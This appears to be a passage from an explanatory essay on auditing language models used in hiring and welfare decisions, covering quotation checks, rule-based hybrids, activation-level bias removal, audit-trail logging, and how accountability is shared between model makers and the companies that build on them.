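The opposite error, crediting people with qualifications they lack, can be much more common. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications and had the models fill in a similar checklist, the models detected their absence between 26 and 87 percent of the time.

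Requiring quotations helps more with qualifications a model invents than with those it overlooks. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a system in which a language model classifies medical records as supporting a bill, contradicting it or lacking required information. If the model returns either of the first two verdicts without a valid quotation, the program downgrades the verdict to "incomplete". In hiring, a similar requirement would catch some invented qualifications, but a model that marks a qualification "absent" has nothing to quote. An employer could instead have a recruiter check every "absent" before the rule rejects anyone.

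*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version for welfare benefits. A language model extracts facts such as income and residency, and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, works out whether the person is eligible. If the facts contradict each other, the network sends the language model back to the text. This check would miss a wrong income that fit the other facts. Leonelli acknowledges that translating text into the network's variables is an unsolved problem.

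Leonelli also argues that Rudin's advice to use interpretable models came before language models became widespread, and that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. A decision tree can't replace the language model for reading a résumé, but the job example shows that a simple rule can still make the decision. How much this helps depends on the facts the rule uses. An applicant can check whether her résumé mentions SQL, but if the rule requires "strong communication skills", the decision effectively depends on the language model's opaque judgement again.

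Language models can also translate the law instead of the applicant's file. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) used a language model to turn the rules of CalFresh, California's food benefit programme, into logical constraints. A second program checked the agency's explanations in 50 appeal cases against these constraints and identified the legal provision behind any conflict. A conflict means the explanation fails to justify the decision, though the decision may still be right. The translation could contain mistakes, but lawyers can check one set of rules before anyone uses it, whereas a résumé screener interprets each applicant's résumé anew.

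### Can an auditor look inside the model?

Developers can also make some of a language model's internal parts readable. They can design the model to score a layer of named concepts, such as "has managed staff", and base its prediction on the sum of those scores, much as in a point score. However, a neural network still computes how strongly each concept applies, so an auditor has to test whether the scores match their labels, as with the text-reading step in the hybrid system.

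Researchers can also study ordinary models. Karvonen and Marks looked for traces of race and gender in the activations, the lists of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. While the model was judging résumés, they changed each activation v to:

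v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is the direction, v·u measures how far the activation v lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Every applicant's activation thus ends up at the same neutral point on the race and gender directions and is otherwise unchanged.

In four models with public parameters, this reduced gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 points to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, even though the researchers had found the directions using other texts. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

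An auditor could use this method to test whether a model's internal representation of race affects its decisions, and a developer could use it to reduce the effect. But both need access to the model's activations, which the makers of leading commercial models do not usually give to outsiders. They also have to know which factor to look for, because a search for race will not reveal that a model penalises career breaks. The method also does not tell a rejected applicant which facts decided her case.

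### What an audit trail has to capture

Keeping records about a model does not require anyone to understand how it works. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes a chronological log that makes tampering detectable and links technical changes to the people who approved them. In one of its scenarios, a bank's mortgage assistant recommends a product that underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was running, what instructions and settings it had, whether anyone had made an emergency change, and who had authorised it. In many companies this information is scattered across code logs, configuration files and emails.

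The version matters because a model's behaviour can change quickly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study that promotes a competing rule-based system, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on eligibility rules with nested exceptions. The model got 10 percent of one set of cases wrong in March 2026 and 1.5 percent wrong in April. An investigator who reran a disputed March decision in April might have got the right answer and wrongly concluded that the applicant had nothing to complain about.

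The log should also keep the exact input and output, because a language model can answer the same question differently on another run. For hiring, Roy and colleagues recommend separate entries for the evidence in the résumé, the model's assessment, any exception a manager authorised and the final decision. Otherwise a reviewer cannot tell whether an applicant without the required SQL skills got an interview because the model misread her résumé or because a manager waived the requirement.

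A record of the model's stated reason proves only that the model produced those words. The rest of the log is more valuable because an auditor can use it to recreate the original conditions, change one detail of the application and see whether the decision changes. This works only if the version of the model that made the decision is still available.

### Who answers when one company builds on another's model?

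A single organisation has usually developed a scoring model. With language models, one company often makes the general model and another builds a hiring or benefits tool on it. The employer or agency that uses the tool may be a third organisation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* accordingly divides the records between the maker and the builder. The maker documents the training data, training runs, tests and reasons for releasing the model. The builder documents why it chose that model, any further training, the instructions it gave the model, its tests and who approved the result. Shared identifiers connect the two sets of records.

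The hiring experiments suggest a similar division of responsibility. The biases that Karvonen and Marks found appeared only after they added details about the company or the selection process, so a maker that tested its model with simple prompts would have missed them. The builder knows what its tool's prompts will contain and can run paired tests on them. Roy and colleagues assess whether the whole configured system is ready for use, and recommend new tests whenever the model, instructions or screening rules change. A builder therefore cannot answer a complaint by citing the maker's general test results.

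But the biases pointed in the same direction in every model and company setting where they appeared, which suggests they came from the models more than from any one company's instructions. Only a model's maker can investigate how training produced them, and often only the maker can correct them inside the model. The maker should have to answer for what its own tests revealed, what it told builders and whether it changed the model without warning.

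If the two companies do not share this information, a rejected applicant could be in the same position as OQ. A builder can reduce this risk by using only models whose makers identify each version, announce changes and keep old versions available for investigations. If no maker will agree to that, the builder still has to justify using such a model to decide who gets a job.
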